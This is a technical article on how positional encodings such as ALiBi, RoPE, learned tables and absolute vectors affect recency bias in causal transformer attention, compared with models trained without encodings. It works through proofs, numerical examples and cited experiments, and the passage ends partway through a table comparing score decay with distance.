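# Positional encodings and recency bias in transformer attention, compared with models trained without them

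## Causal attention, positional encodings and what "recency bias" measures

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence as a vector of numbers and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention moves information between tokens, but in its plainest form it ignores word order. Most transformers therefore include a positional encoding, which supplies information about where tokens stand in the sequence. Many encodings are supposed to make attention favour nearby tokens. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so "nearby" means "recent", and this preference is called recency bias. Some transformers have no positional encoding (NoPE) and still handle word order fairly well, so it makes sense to ask how much of the preference for recent tokens comes from the encodings.

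### One causal attention head

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation, and the central formula has hardly changed since. Number the tokens from 1, the earliest. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much two tokens match, and values hold the information that the head passes on. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the head computes a content score

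$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. It also tends to grow with $d$, and Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that very large scores leave the next step with gradients too small to learn from.

That step is softmax, but first comes the causal mask. A language model has to predict a token without access to it, so the mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ is greater than $i$. Softmax then converts each row of scores into attention weights:

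$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{i} e^{s_{ik}}} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i.$$

The weights in a row are positive and add up to 1. The head's output at position $i$ is the average of the values at positions 1 to $i$, weighted by row $i$. The weights depend only on the differences between scores in the same row. Adding 5 to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, while raising one score by 1 relative to another multiplies the ratio of their weights by $e$, about 2.7.

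A layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original design) and combines their outputs. A residual connection then adds the layer's input to its output, so each token keeps part of its earlier representation, and layer normalization rescales the vectors to a standard size. Many later models normalize before attention instead. A feed-forward network follows, with the same weights at every position. It doesn't move information between tokens, so a token's vector gets information about other tokens only through attention.

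### Where word order can come from

The content score depends only on what the two vectors contain, not on their positions $i$ and $j$. Without the mask, each query averages over the whole sequence, so shuffling the tokens only changes the order of the terms in the sum, and every token gets the same vector as before. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes this as $\text{Attn}(PX) = P\,\text{Attn}(X)$, where $X$ holds the token vectors and $P$ is any reordering of them. "Dog" would get the same vector in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Adding layers doesn't help, since each has the same symmetry.

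The causal mask breaks the symmetry because the set of tokens in the average now depends on position. Token 1 averages over itself alone, token 2 over two tokens, and token 3 over three. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof, in which swapping a token that the mask hides from a query with one that it leaves visible changes that query's output.

A causal transformer without positional encodings needs at least two layers before its final prediction can depend on the order of the earlier tokens. In the first layer, the last token averages over all the earlier tokens, so shuffling them doesn't change its output. But shuffling gives the earlier tokens different predecessors, which changes their own first-layer outputs, and the last token averages over those outputs in the second layer.

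Tsai and colleagues also tried removing the encoding. In a German-to-English translation model, removing it only from the causally masked part slightly lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 34.71 to 34.49. Removing it everywhere lowered the score to 14.47. In a pure language model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, rose from 24.28 with their best encoding to 30.92 with none, about the same as with the original transformer's encoding (30.97).

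### Absolute, additive and rotary encodings, and none

Absolute encodings assign a vector to each position and add it to the token's embedding before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sines and cosines of the position, with wavelengths from $2\pi$ to $10{,}000 \cdot 2\pi$. They also tried a table of learned vectors, one per position, and found nearly identical results. GPT-3 uses a learned table, which has no entries for positions beyond a fixed maximum length. In both versions, the position vector passes through the same query and key matrices as the content, so position affects $s_{ij}$ but can't be read off as a separate part of the score.

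Additive relative encodings leave the embeddings unchanged and add a positional term $b_{ij}$ to each content score $s_{ij}$ before the softmax. The language model T5 learns this term as a table with one entry per distance, except that all distances beyond a threshold share an entry. These entries need not fall as distance grows. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduces ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", which makes the term fall linearly with distance by setting $b_{ij} = -m(i-j)$. The slope $m$ differs between heads and stays fixed during training. With eight heads, the slopes halve from head to head, from 1/2 to 1/256. For a token ten places back, the steepest head multiplies the attention weight, relative to the query's own token at equal content scores, by $e^{-5}$ (less than 0.01), and the shallowest by about 0.96. Press and colleagues describe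 the method as having an "inductive bias towards recency".

Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, is the most common choice in recent large models. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, rotate queries and keys instead of adding anything. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats a pair as an arrow in the plane, and turns it by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. In the dot product of a query turned by $i\theta$ and a key turned by $j\theta$, only the difference between the angles survives:

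$$(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j).$$

Thus the score depends on both content and distance, but the two are multiplied together, so there is no separate $b_{ij}$ to remove. Su and colleagues list a decay of dependency with distance among RoPE's properties, but Li argues that this decay does not hold for every query, key and head.

NoPE means none of the above. For years the standard view was that a transformer without an encoding could not work properly, and Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, showed that for causal language models this was wrong. They trained models from scratch with three different encodings and with none, on Wikipedia text (WikiText-103, 247 million parameters) and on part of the Pile, a large English corpus (1.3 billion parameters). They also trained bidirectional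 models, which fill in hidden words and have no causal mask. These are the perplexities:

| Encoding | Causal, WikiText-103 | Causal, the Pile | Bidirectional, the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned | 20.42 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal | 20.16 | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 | 4.00 |

The causal and bidirectional columns are for different tasks, so only scores within the same column can be compared. Without a positional encoding, the bidirectional model fails, while the causal models perform slightly but consistently worse, with the largest gap against ALiBi. That gap shrinks as models grow (from 2.21 at 125 million parameters to 0.59 at 1.3 billion) and widens as sequences lengthen (from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048).

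To find out whether the NoPE model represents position internally, Haviv and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict each token's position from its vector at a given layer. At the first layer the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers it could locate tokens roughly, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as on the model with learned position vectors. The language model also relies on this information. When they shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. They conjectured that the causal mask allows the model to estimate how many tokens precede each position. Some of this may not require training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that probes recover position from a causal transformer with random,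 frozen weights and random input vectors, and do better with more layers.

### Scores, weights and cumulative influence

"Attention favours recent tokens" can refer to three different numbers, which the literature does not consistently distinguish. Press and colleagues, for instance, use "attention scores" for both the inputs and the outputs of softmax. Here the attention score is the input to softmax, after any positional term or rotation is applied, and the attention weight $A_{ij}$ is the share that softmax outputs.

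The remaining quantity, cumulative influence $P_{ij}$, is how much the original input token $j$ contributes to the vector at position $i$ after many layers. It differs from the attention weights because in a deep layer the vector at position $j$ already mixes token $j$ with earlier tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes estimating it by multiplying the layers' attention matrices together, a method called attention rollout. To allow for the residual connection, each matrix $A$ is replaced by $\tfrac{1}{2}I + \tfrac{1}{2}A$, where the identity matrix $I$ represents each token keeping its own vector. On a six-layer model without a causal mask, the paper compares raw weights and rollout with the effect of blanking out each input word. The rank correlation for raw weights fell from 0.69 in the first layer to −0.11 in the third, and recovered only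 to 0.29 in the last. For rollout it rose to 0.71 in the last layer. Rollout is an approximation, since it ignores the feed-forward networks and the value matrices' effect on the vectors. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that in a causal model it will lean toward the first tokens.

These quantities can differ widely, as in a small example with four tokens and three layers. Every content score is zero, and an ALiBi term with slope 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the attention weight with each step back. All three layers use the same attention matrix, and the relevant row is the one for token 4.

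| For the query at token 4 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | −2.08 | −1.39 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Attention weight in each layer | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Cumulative influence after three layers, no residual connection | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Cumulative influence after three layers, half residual | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

Every layer favours recent tokens, but without the residual connection the cumulative influence has exactly the opposite order, because the mask lets information travel in only one direction. Token 4 draws on token 3, which has already drawn on tokens 1 and 2, and each layer adds another chance to step back. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so any influence traced back to it stays there. With the same attention weights, recent tokens again have the most influence if attention and the residual connection are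 mixed equally, as Abnar and Zuidema do. Recency in attention weights is therefore little evidence about cumulative influence unless the number of layers and the strength of the residual path are also known.

Scores and weights are more closely related, because softmax preserves order within a row, so the highest score gets the highest weight. Their orders can differ after averaging over many texts, which is how researchers usually report them. Keep the four tokens and the ALiBi term, but suppose token 1 has a content score of +5 in half of all texts and −5 in the other half. Its content score averages zero, so the average scores are the ones in the table and still rise toward token 4. The average weights, however, are 0.46, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.31. Token 1 now has the highest average weight because softmax is exponential, so a large positive score raises the weight far more than an equally large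 negative score lowers it.

Equal scores can also give different weights in different rows. In the example, a token's score for itself is zero at every position, but its weight on itself falls from 1 for token 1 to 0.67, 0.57 and 0.53 for the next three, because the sum that normalizes the weights has more terms in later rows. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, identify this growing sum as one source of the absolute-position patterns in the attention of models with RoPE, which is designed to encode only the distance between tokens. When they removed the causal mask from three such models, the patterns shrank to between 9% and 35% of their original size.

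### What to compare an encoding with

"Relative to no encoding" is also ambiguous. It can mean keeping every content score fixed, computing softmax with and without the positional term $b_{ij}$, and comparing the results. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this type for cumulative influence. For a single row, a short proof shows that a term favouring later tokens moves weight toward them.

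It can also mean training two models separately, one with the encoding and one without. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared models trained with absolute encoding, T5's table, ALiBi, RoPE and no positional encoding (NoPE). Each model had about 107 million weights and identical hyperparameters, and the comparison covered ten tasks with three random seeds. The content scores also differ between such models, because each model learned its query and key matrices with or without the encoding.

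A theorem about the fixed calculation therefore does not settle what separately trained models do, because training can compensate in either direction. In the four-token example, an ALiBi model can learn a content score of 2.08 for token 1 when the task requires that token, which cancels the penalty exactly. A NoPE model can learn a distance preference that is not built in. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that there are weights with which the first layer writes each token's absolute position into its vector and later layers produce scores that split into a content part and a part depending only on distance. There is also evidence that causal models without an encoding come to favor nearby tokens. The NoPE baseline may therefore have a recency bias of its own, which could in principle be as large as that of the model with the encoding.

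Some experiments fall between these comparisons because they change the attention of a trained model without retraining it. Ruscio and colleagues switched RoPE off inside trained models, and the absolute-position patterns they were measuring grew by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2. This result doesn't show how NoPE models behave, since the weights in these networks had adapted to the rotation that was removed. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) instead adds a recency term in its first experiment, to a trained model and only at run time. Both interventions also differ from the theorem's calculation, in which Herasimchyk and colleagues hold the content scores fixed in every layer. Changing the attention in layer 1 changes the vectors that reach layer 2, and so the content scores there.

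Researchers commonly believe that positional encodings favour recent tokens. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Behind RoPE* that positional encodings generally encourage higher scores for tokens that are closer together. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that both ALiBi-style terms and RoPE make attention decay with distance within each attention map. Neither statement compares separately trained models. The claim examined here, in its usual broad form, is that positional encodings bias a causal transformer's attention toward more recent tokens, compared with a transformer that has no positional encoding.

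## How a recency-favouring term moves weight in one softmax row

If the content scores for one query in one attention head stay fixed, adding a positional term that never decreases from one token to the next moves attention weight toward later tokens. This is the narrowest version of the recency claim, and its proof does not depend on training, depth or the text.

Weight moves toward later tokens when, for every cut-off $k$, the first $k$ tokens together hold no more weight than before, and for some $k$ they hold less. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. It implies that the attention-weighted average of any quantity that rises with position, such as the position itself, cannot fall.

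### Proof for a single row

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove the result by switching the positional term on gradually. For a query at position $i$, let

$$\pi_\theta(j) = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + \theta b_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{i} e^{s_{il} + \theta b_{il}}}, \qquad 0 \le \theta \le 1.$$

At $\theta = 0$ this is the row without the positional term, and at $\theta = 1$ it is the row with all of it. As $\theta$ grows, the weight of token $j$ changes at the rate

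$$\frac{d\pi_\theta(j)}{d\theta} = \pi_\theta(j)\,\bigl(b_{ij} - \bar b_\theta\bigr),$$

where $\bar b_\theta$ is the attention-weighted average of the positional term over the row. The average appears because softmax divides by the row's sum, which changes as well. A token gains weight when its term is above the average and loses weight when its term is below.

Now let $F_k(\theta)$ be the total weight of the first $k$ tokens. Adding up their rates gives

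$$\frac{dF_k}{d\theta} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_\theta(j)\,\bigl(b_{ij} - \bar b_\theta\bigr) = \text{Cov}_{\pi_\theta}(h_k, b_{i\cdot}),$$

where $h_k(j)$ is 1 for the first $k$ tokens and 0 for the rest, and the covariance treats $j$ as a random position drawn with probabilities $\pi_\theta$. As $j$ increases, $h_k$ never rises and $b_{ij}$ never falls, so their covariance can't be positive. Since $h_k$ takes only the values 0 and 1, the covariance also has a simpler form:

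$$\frac{dF_k}{d\theta} = F_k\,(1 - F_k)\,\bigl(\bar b_{\text{first } k} - \bar b_{\text{rest}}\bigr).$$

The bracket is the average term among the first $k$ tokens minus the average term among the others. No term in the first group exceeds any term in the second, so the bracket is zero or negative, and $F_k$ never rises as $\theta$ goes from 0 to 1. If the term is the same for every token, it has no effect on the softmax. Otherwise, $F_k$ falls strictly at every cut-off before the last token.

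Dividing both sides of the simpler form by $F_k(1 - F_k)$ shows that the log odds of the first $k$ tokens against the rest change at exactly the rate in the bracket. For ALiBi, the gap between the two averages is at least $m$, when all the weight is on the two tokens next to the cut-off, and at most $m(i-1)$, when it is all on the first and last tokens of the row. ALiBi therefore divides the odds of the early tokens by a factor between $e^m$ and $e^{m(i-1)}$, and the content scores determine the exact factor for each row.

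The proof holds for any content scores, and the positional term need not be linear. It does require that the term never decrease as $j$ increases, and no weaker condition would work for all texts. If $b_{ij}$ were larger than $b_{i,j+1}$ for some $j$, one could pick content scores that put nearly all the weight on those two tokens, and adding the term would then move weight to the earlier one. ALiBi meets the condition by construction, but T5's learned table may not, and RoPE has no separate term to check. The result covers only one layer, and Herasimchyk and colleagues need an extra assumption to extend it to cumulative influence.

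### Five tokens with and without the penalty

Suppose the query is the fifth token, all five content scores are equal, and the ALiBi slope is again $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), so each step back halves the weight. This slope is realistic because Press and colleagues start their sequence of slopes at $2^{-8/n}$ for $n$ heads, which is about 0.71 for 16 heads.

Without the penalty, each token gets 1/5 of the weight. With it, the weights are 1/31, 2/31, 4/31, 8/31 and 16/31. The first two tokens' combined share falls from 40% to about 10%, and the average position moves from 3 to about 4.2. The last two rows of the table repeat the calculation for a case where token 1 matches the query so well that, before any penalty, it gets 64 times the weight of each other token.

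| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional term | −2.77 | −2.08 | −1.39 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Equal content, no term | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Equal content, with term | 3.2% | 6.5% | 12.9% | 25.8% | 51.6% |
| Token 1 favoured, no term | 94.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Token 1 favoured, with term | 68.1% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 8.5% | 17.0% |

In the second case, token 1 loses more than a quarter of its weight but still holds four times as much as the most recent token. The theorem is about the change between two rows, so a row can favour the earliest token both before and after the recency term is added. The most recent token would overtake token 1 here only if token 1's content advantage were less than a factor of 16, or a difference of 2.77 in content score.

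The factor of 64 corresponds to a score lead of 4.16, which is within the ordinary range for trained models. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Google's open Gemma models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The gap averaged 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model, ranging from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads, and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter model, where one head reached 32.74.

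Token 2 in the last row of the table has a penalty of 2.08, yet its weight rises from 1.5% to 2.1%. The weights in a row must sum to 1, so the weight that token 1 loses goes to the others. Token 2 gains because its penalty is smaller than the row's average penalty, most of which comes from token 1. A penalty on far tokens is equivalent to a bonus for near ones. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Attention Goes Blind* that a widely used implementation of BLOOM, an open multilingual model with ALiBi, adds $mj$, a bonus that grows with position, instead of subtracting $m(i-j)$. The two versions differ by $mi$, which is the same for every token in the row, so the weights are identical.

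An early token can also outweigh the penalty in practice. Schröder and colleagues cite work by Schallon (2026) on ALiBi models in which a notable share of heads attended mainly to the beginning-of-sequence token. Such a head puts less weight on the first token than it would with the same content scores and no penalty, but its attention map would not look recency-biased.

### The effect of text length

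Five tokens are too few to show the largest difference between the two kinds of row. With equal content scores, a NoPE head gives each of $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$, so the last $w$ tokens together hold $w/n$, which shrinks toward zero as the text grows. With ALiBi the weights form a geometric series, and the last $w$ tokens hold

$$\frac{1 - e^{-mw}}{1 - e^{-mn}},$$

which settles at $1 - e^{-mw}$, however long the text becomes. The table gives the share of the last ten tokens for the steepest and shallowest slopes of an eight-head layer.

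| Text length | NoPE | ALiBi, slope 1/256 | ALiBi, slope 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 tokens | 10% | 11.8% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 tokens | 1% | 3.9% | 99.3% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.1% | 3.8% | 99.3% |

A head with the steepest slope has the same short window at any text length. The shallowest head is almost indistinguishable from a NoPE head at 100 tokens, but at 10,000 it gives the last ten tokens 38 times as much weight as a NoPE head does. The recency bias an encoding adds to a row therefore depends on text length as well as slope, and a comparison on short inputs can miss most of the effect in the shallow heads.

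Real content scores are not equal, but the same contrast holds as long as they stay within a limited range. Veličković and colleagues prove that if the highest and lowest scores in a row of $n$ tokens never differ by more than $\delta$, every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$. Every weight, including that of the best match, must therefore shrink in proportion to $1/n$. For example, a token that leads all the others by 5.69, the average spread in the smaller Gemma model, holds 75% of the weight among 100 tokens but only 7% among 4,000. The researchers call this dispersion and observed it in a small network with one attention head, trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head put nearly all its weight on the right item at those sizes, but the weights spread out toward uniform as the researchers kept doubling the size of the set.

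Dispersion is provably unavoidable in any transformer with a finite vocabulary whose scores are plain dot products. A finite vocabulary gives a bounded set of input vectors. Each feed-forward layer maps a bounded set to another bounded set, and attention only averages vectors, so the scores stay bounded at every depth, regardless of length.

ALiBi's penalty grows without limit, so it breaks the condition of the proof. If the content scores alone have a spread of $\delta$, then in an arbitrarily long text the ratio between the weight beyond the last $w$ tokens and the weight within them is at most

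$$\frac{e^{\delta - mw}}{1 - e^{-mw}}.$$

With a spread of 5.69 and a slope of 1/2, the last 20 tokens keep more than 98% of the weight, whatever the content. With a slope of 1/256, it takes about the last 1,460 tokens to guarantee half. These guarantees also require the penalty to grow without limit as distance increases. T5's penalty doesn't, because all large distances share one table entry, so its weights disperse like those of a NoPE head once the text is long enough, even if the table favours recent tokens throughout.

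The same calculations give the score lead a distant token needs for a head to find it. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, derive the lead that a few high-scoring tokens need over equal competitors. Without a positional term, a single token needs a lead of $\ln(n-1)$ to hold half the weight, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000. This lead grows slowly with length and doesn't depend on where the token is. With ALiBi, a token $d$ steps back needs a lead large enough to offset its penalty of $md$ and still outweigh the recent tokens. At a distance of 1,000, that lead is about 9.4 with a slope of 1/256, which some Gemma heads could produce, and about 501 with a slope of 1/2, far beyond any score spread that Veličković and colleagues measured.

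Several groups counteract dispersion by multiplying all scores by a factor that grows with length. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified model in which too small a factor makes all tokens' vectors collapse to one direction, while too large a factor leaves each token attending only to itself. The boundary is at $\log n$. Other analyses arrived at $(\log n)^{1/2}$ or $(\log n)^2$. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) reconciles these results by showing that the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the top of the row. A recency-favouring term changes this count. With equal content, all $n$ tokens in a NoPE row tie for the top score, whereas in an ALiBi row with slope $m$ only about $g/m$ tokens lie within a gap $g$ of the top,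 however much older text is added. By Hayase and Karakida's criterion, the ALiBi row needs no correction for length. Applying one to the full attention score would multiply the slope by the same factor and make the head more local.

### Exact zeros, from α-entmax and from rounding

Since $e^x$ is always positive, softmax gives every visible token some weight, however large its penalty. In the limit of a very steep slope the row approaches full weight on the query's own token but never reaches it. Vasylenko and colleagues study a replacement for softmax, α-entmax, which does produce exact zeros. For scores $z_j$ and a parameter $\alpha > 1$, the weights are

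$$A_{ij} = \bigl[(\alpha - 1) z_j - \tau\bigr]_+^{1/(\alpha - 1)},$$

where the subscript $+$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the threshold $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the row sum to 1. Any token whose score is too low for the threshold gets no weight. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 the formula turns into softmax, and larger values of $\alpha$ give more zeros.

In the five-token example with equal content and slope $\ln 2$, softmax gave the tokens 3%, 6%, 13%, 26% and 52%. α-entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ gives them 0, 0, 2.5%, 25.3% and 72.2%. With $\alpha = 2$, only the last two tokens get nonzero weight, at 15% and 85%. Without the ALiBi penalty, α-entmax gives all five tokens 20%, just as softmax does, so the zeros come from the penalty and the threshold together.

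The argument that weight moves toward later tokens still holds for $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. The total weight on the first $k$ tokens changes in proportion to a covariance with the same sign as before, but each token with nonzero weight now counts in proportion to $A_{ij}^{2-\alpha}$ instead of $A_{ij}$.

Under α-entmax, ALiBi's penalty becomes a hard cut-off. No weight can exceed 1, so the threshold can be no lower than $\alpha - 1$ times the row's top score, minus 1. The query's own token has no penalty, so that top score is at least as high as the lowest content score in the row. A token $d$ steps back scores at most the highest content score minus $md$. Putting these together, its weight is exactly zero once

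$$d \ge \frac{1}{m}\left(\delta + \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is again the spread of the content scores. Vasylenko and colleagues prove a slightly looser version of this bound. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and a spread of 5.69, a head with slope 1/2 can't attend to anything 16 or more tokens back, and a head with slope 1/256 can't see past about 1,970.

In a sparse α-entmax head without a positional term, a token whose score leads all others by at least 2 keeps all the weight when $\alpha = 1.5$, whether it has 100 competitors or 100,000. Adding a token whose score is below the threshold leaves every other weight unchanged, whereas in softmax each added token takes a little weight from all the others. So α-entmax can remove dispersion without favouring any position, and it produces a window of recent tokens only when combined with a distance penalty.

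Softmax can produce exact zeros because computers round very small numbers to zero. Schröder and colleagues calculated when this happens to the exponentials in an ALiBi row. $e^x$ rounds to zero when $x$ is below about −92.2 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, and below about −103.3 in the standard 32-bit format. Most implementations subtract the row's highest score before exponentiating, which prevents overflow but not rounding to zero. When all tokens have equal content scores, a bfloat16 head with slope 1/2 gives zero weight to every token 185 or more positions back. The distance is 131 tokens for a slope of $1/\sqrt 2$ and about 23,600 for 1/256. A token with a high content score keeps a nonzero weight somewhat farther back, especially in heads with small slopes. At slope 1/256, one extra point of score offsets 256 tokens of distance.

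For a query at position 2,048 in a 16-head layer, Schröder and colleagues calculate that 35.6% of the weights are exactly zero, averaged over heads. The fractions they measured in three trained models with ALiBi (BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT) closely followed the curve calculated from the slopes alone. Losing these weights from the row's sum in principle gives the remaining tokens more weight, but in an equal-content row the gain is tiny because each lost weight is at most around $10^{-40}$ of the largest.

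To test whether the zeros do harm, Schröder and colleagues trained models with 148 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, with five random seeds per configuration. In one configuration they stopped the penalty at −87, so that it could not push a weight to zero. The validation loss was 2.846 with and without this floor. Scores for retrieving a passphrase or a fact from a long text, measured as the area under the accuracy curve over distance, differed by no more than the variation between seeds: 0.80 against 0.76 for passphrases and 0.65 against 0.64 for single facts, within the training length. Schröder and colleagues suggest that the zeros might still matter during training, because an exact zero passes no gradient back to the distant token while a tiny weight passes a little. But the models with the floor had those tiny weights throughout training and did no better, which counts against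 the idea at this scale.

The shape of the penalty had a much larger effect. Schröder and colleagues replaced the distance $d$ with $\log(d+1)$, which still favours recent tokens, so the theorem applies unchanged. Equal-content weights then fall off as the power $(d+1)^{-m}$ instead of exponentially. The sum of these powers stays finite in a long text only if $m$ is greater than 1, and ALiBi's default slopes are all smaller. With those slopes, recent tokens no longer keep a fixed share of the weight, and the last ten tokens lose weight as the text grows, though more slowly than in a NoPE head. Schröder and colleagues also tried slopes matched to the logarithm, which run from about 2.6 down to 1.02 and so keep a fixed share for recent tokens in every head. Beyond the training length, the passphrase score rose from 0.05 with standard ALiBi to 0.55 with logarithmic distances and default slopes,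 and to 0.80 with the matched slopes. For single facts, the scores were 0.13, 0.06 and 0.67, in the same order. Scores varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of about 0.25 for several of them, but the gap between the matched slopes and standard ALiBi is larger.

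## Which encodings favour recent tokens

The single-row proof applies to ALiBi, whose positional term never decreases toward later tokens, but it does not show whether T5's learned table, absolute encodings or RoPE favour recent tokens. Researchers still disagree about RoPE, and much of the disagreement is about how well queries and keys match before the rotation.

### Additive terms, fixed and learned

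KERPLE, a later relative of ALiBi, meets the same condition. It learns its penalty during training, but only within a restricted form. In one version the term is $-r_1 \ln(1 + r_2 d)$, where $d = i - j$ is the distance and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are learned parameters that must be positive. The penalty therefore always grows with distance.

For ALiBi, Wu and colleagues prove that if the content scores stay in a fixed range, every attention weight in a layer lies between two constant multiples of $e^{-md}$, and neither constant depends on the length of the text.

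The closest evidence on the values models learn in free tables such as T5's comes from *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026). They trained language models with RoPE and added a learned term for each head and each distance up to 512 tokens, with zero beyond that. In the first layer, the learned terms fell almost linearly with distance, much as ALiBi's do. From the second layer to about the tenth, they followed the same pattern at roughly half the size. In the upper layers, they were positive for immediate neighbours, dropped sharply below zero within about ten tokens, rose back to zero between 10 and 100 tokens, and stayed there.

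In those upper layers the term does not meet the condition. Suppose it is −1 at distance 10 and 0 at distance 100, and the content scores put nearly all the weight on two tokens at those distances. Adding the term then multiplies the older token's odds against the nearer one by $e$, so weight moves toward the older token. The cut-off at 512 can have the same effect, because if a head's term is still negative there, all tokens beyond the cut-off get a higher term. RoPE was active in the same heads and may have produced part of the positional effect, so a table trained without it could learn a different shape. Still, the result shows that training does not always produce a decay.

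### Absolute encodings

Write $x_j$ for a token's embedding, $p_j$ for its position vector and $W$ for the product of the query and key matrices. Leaving out normalization, the first-layer score is proportional to

$$(x_i + p_i)^\top W (x_j + p_j) = x_i^\top W x_j + x_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W x_j + p_i^\top W p_j.$$

Position enters three of the four terms, and only the last depends on positions alone. With sinusoidal vectors and $W$ equal to the identity matrix, the last term would be a sum of cosines of the distance, each largest at distance zero, so recent tokens would tend to score higher. But training sets $W$, and a different $W$ can move the peak to another distance or make distant tokens score highest. The second term also lets a query with particular content give a high score to a fixed position, such as the first, however far away it is. A model with an absolute encoding can therefore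 learn to favour either recent or distant tokens, and the encoding alone does not determine which.

### How RoPE changes a score with distance

In queries and keys with $D$ entries, RoPE turns pair $l$ of the $D/2$ pairs by

$$\theta_l = B^{-2(l-1)/D}$$

radians per token. The base $B$ was 10,000 in the original design, and Llama 3 uses 500,000. In the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, Gemma 7B, each head has 128 pairs. The fastest turns by one radian per token and comes full circle in about six tokens. The slowest turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token and needs roughly 58,000 tokens.

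For a single pair, let $\phi$ be the angle from the query's arrow to the key's arrow before any rotation. It depends only on content. The rotation changes this angle to $\phi - d\theta$. Adding up the pairs gives the whole score:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}} \sum_{l=1}^{D/2} |q_l|\,|k_l| \cos(\phi_l - d\,\theta_l).$$

If the content angle $\phi$ is zero, the pair's contribution is largest at the query's own token and falls with distance until the pair has made half a turn. Otherwise the contribution peaks at $d = \phi/\theta$. A slow pair with $\theta$ = 1/10,000 and $\phi$ = 0.1 radians (about six degrees) peaks 1,000 tokens back. If $\phi = \pi$, the contribution is lowest at the query's own token and rises with distance.

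To compare RoPE with an additive encoding, subtract the score that the same query and key would have without rotation. For one pair, the change is

$$|q|\,|k|\,\bigl[\cos(\phi - d\theta) - \cos\phi\bigr] \approx |q|\,|k|\,\bigl[d\theta \sin\phi - \tfrac{1}{2}(d\theta)^2 \cos\phi\bigr],$$

where the approximation holds while $d\theta$ is small. This change plays the role of $b_{ij}$ in the single-row proof. For content angles between 0 and 180 degrees the first part is positive, so the score initially rises with distance. For the other half of the circle it falls. The proof applies to a RoPE row if, for example, every content angle is zero, all keys have the same length, and the text is shorter than half a turn of the fastest pair in use. It doesn't apply to RoPE rows in general.

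To show how large the decay can be, the table lists how much the score falls with distance for a perfectly aligned query and key. Their score at distance zero is 5.69, a typical size for score differences in Gemma. In one column, the whole score comes from a pair with $\theta$ = 1/10,000. In another, it comes equally from all 128 pairs and is smoothed over neighbouring distances.

| Distance | ALiBi, slope 1/256 | RoPE, slowest pair only | RoPE, all pairs equally |
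|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | under 0.001 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.39 | under 0.001 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.03 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 39 | 2.6 | 5.9 |

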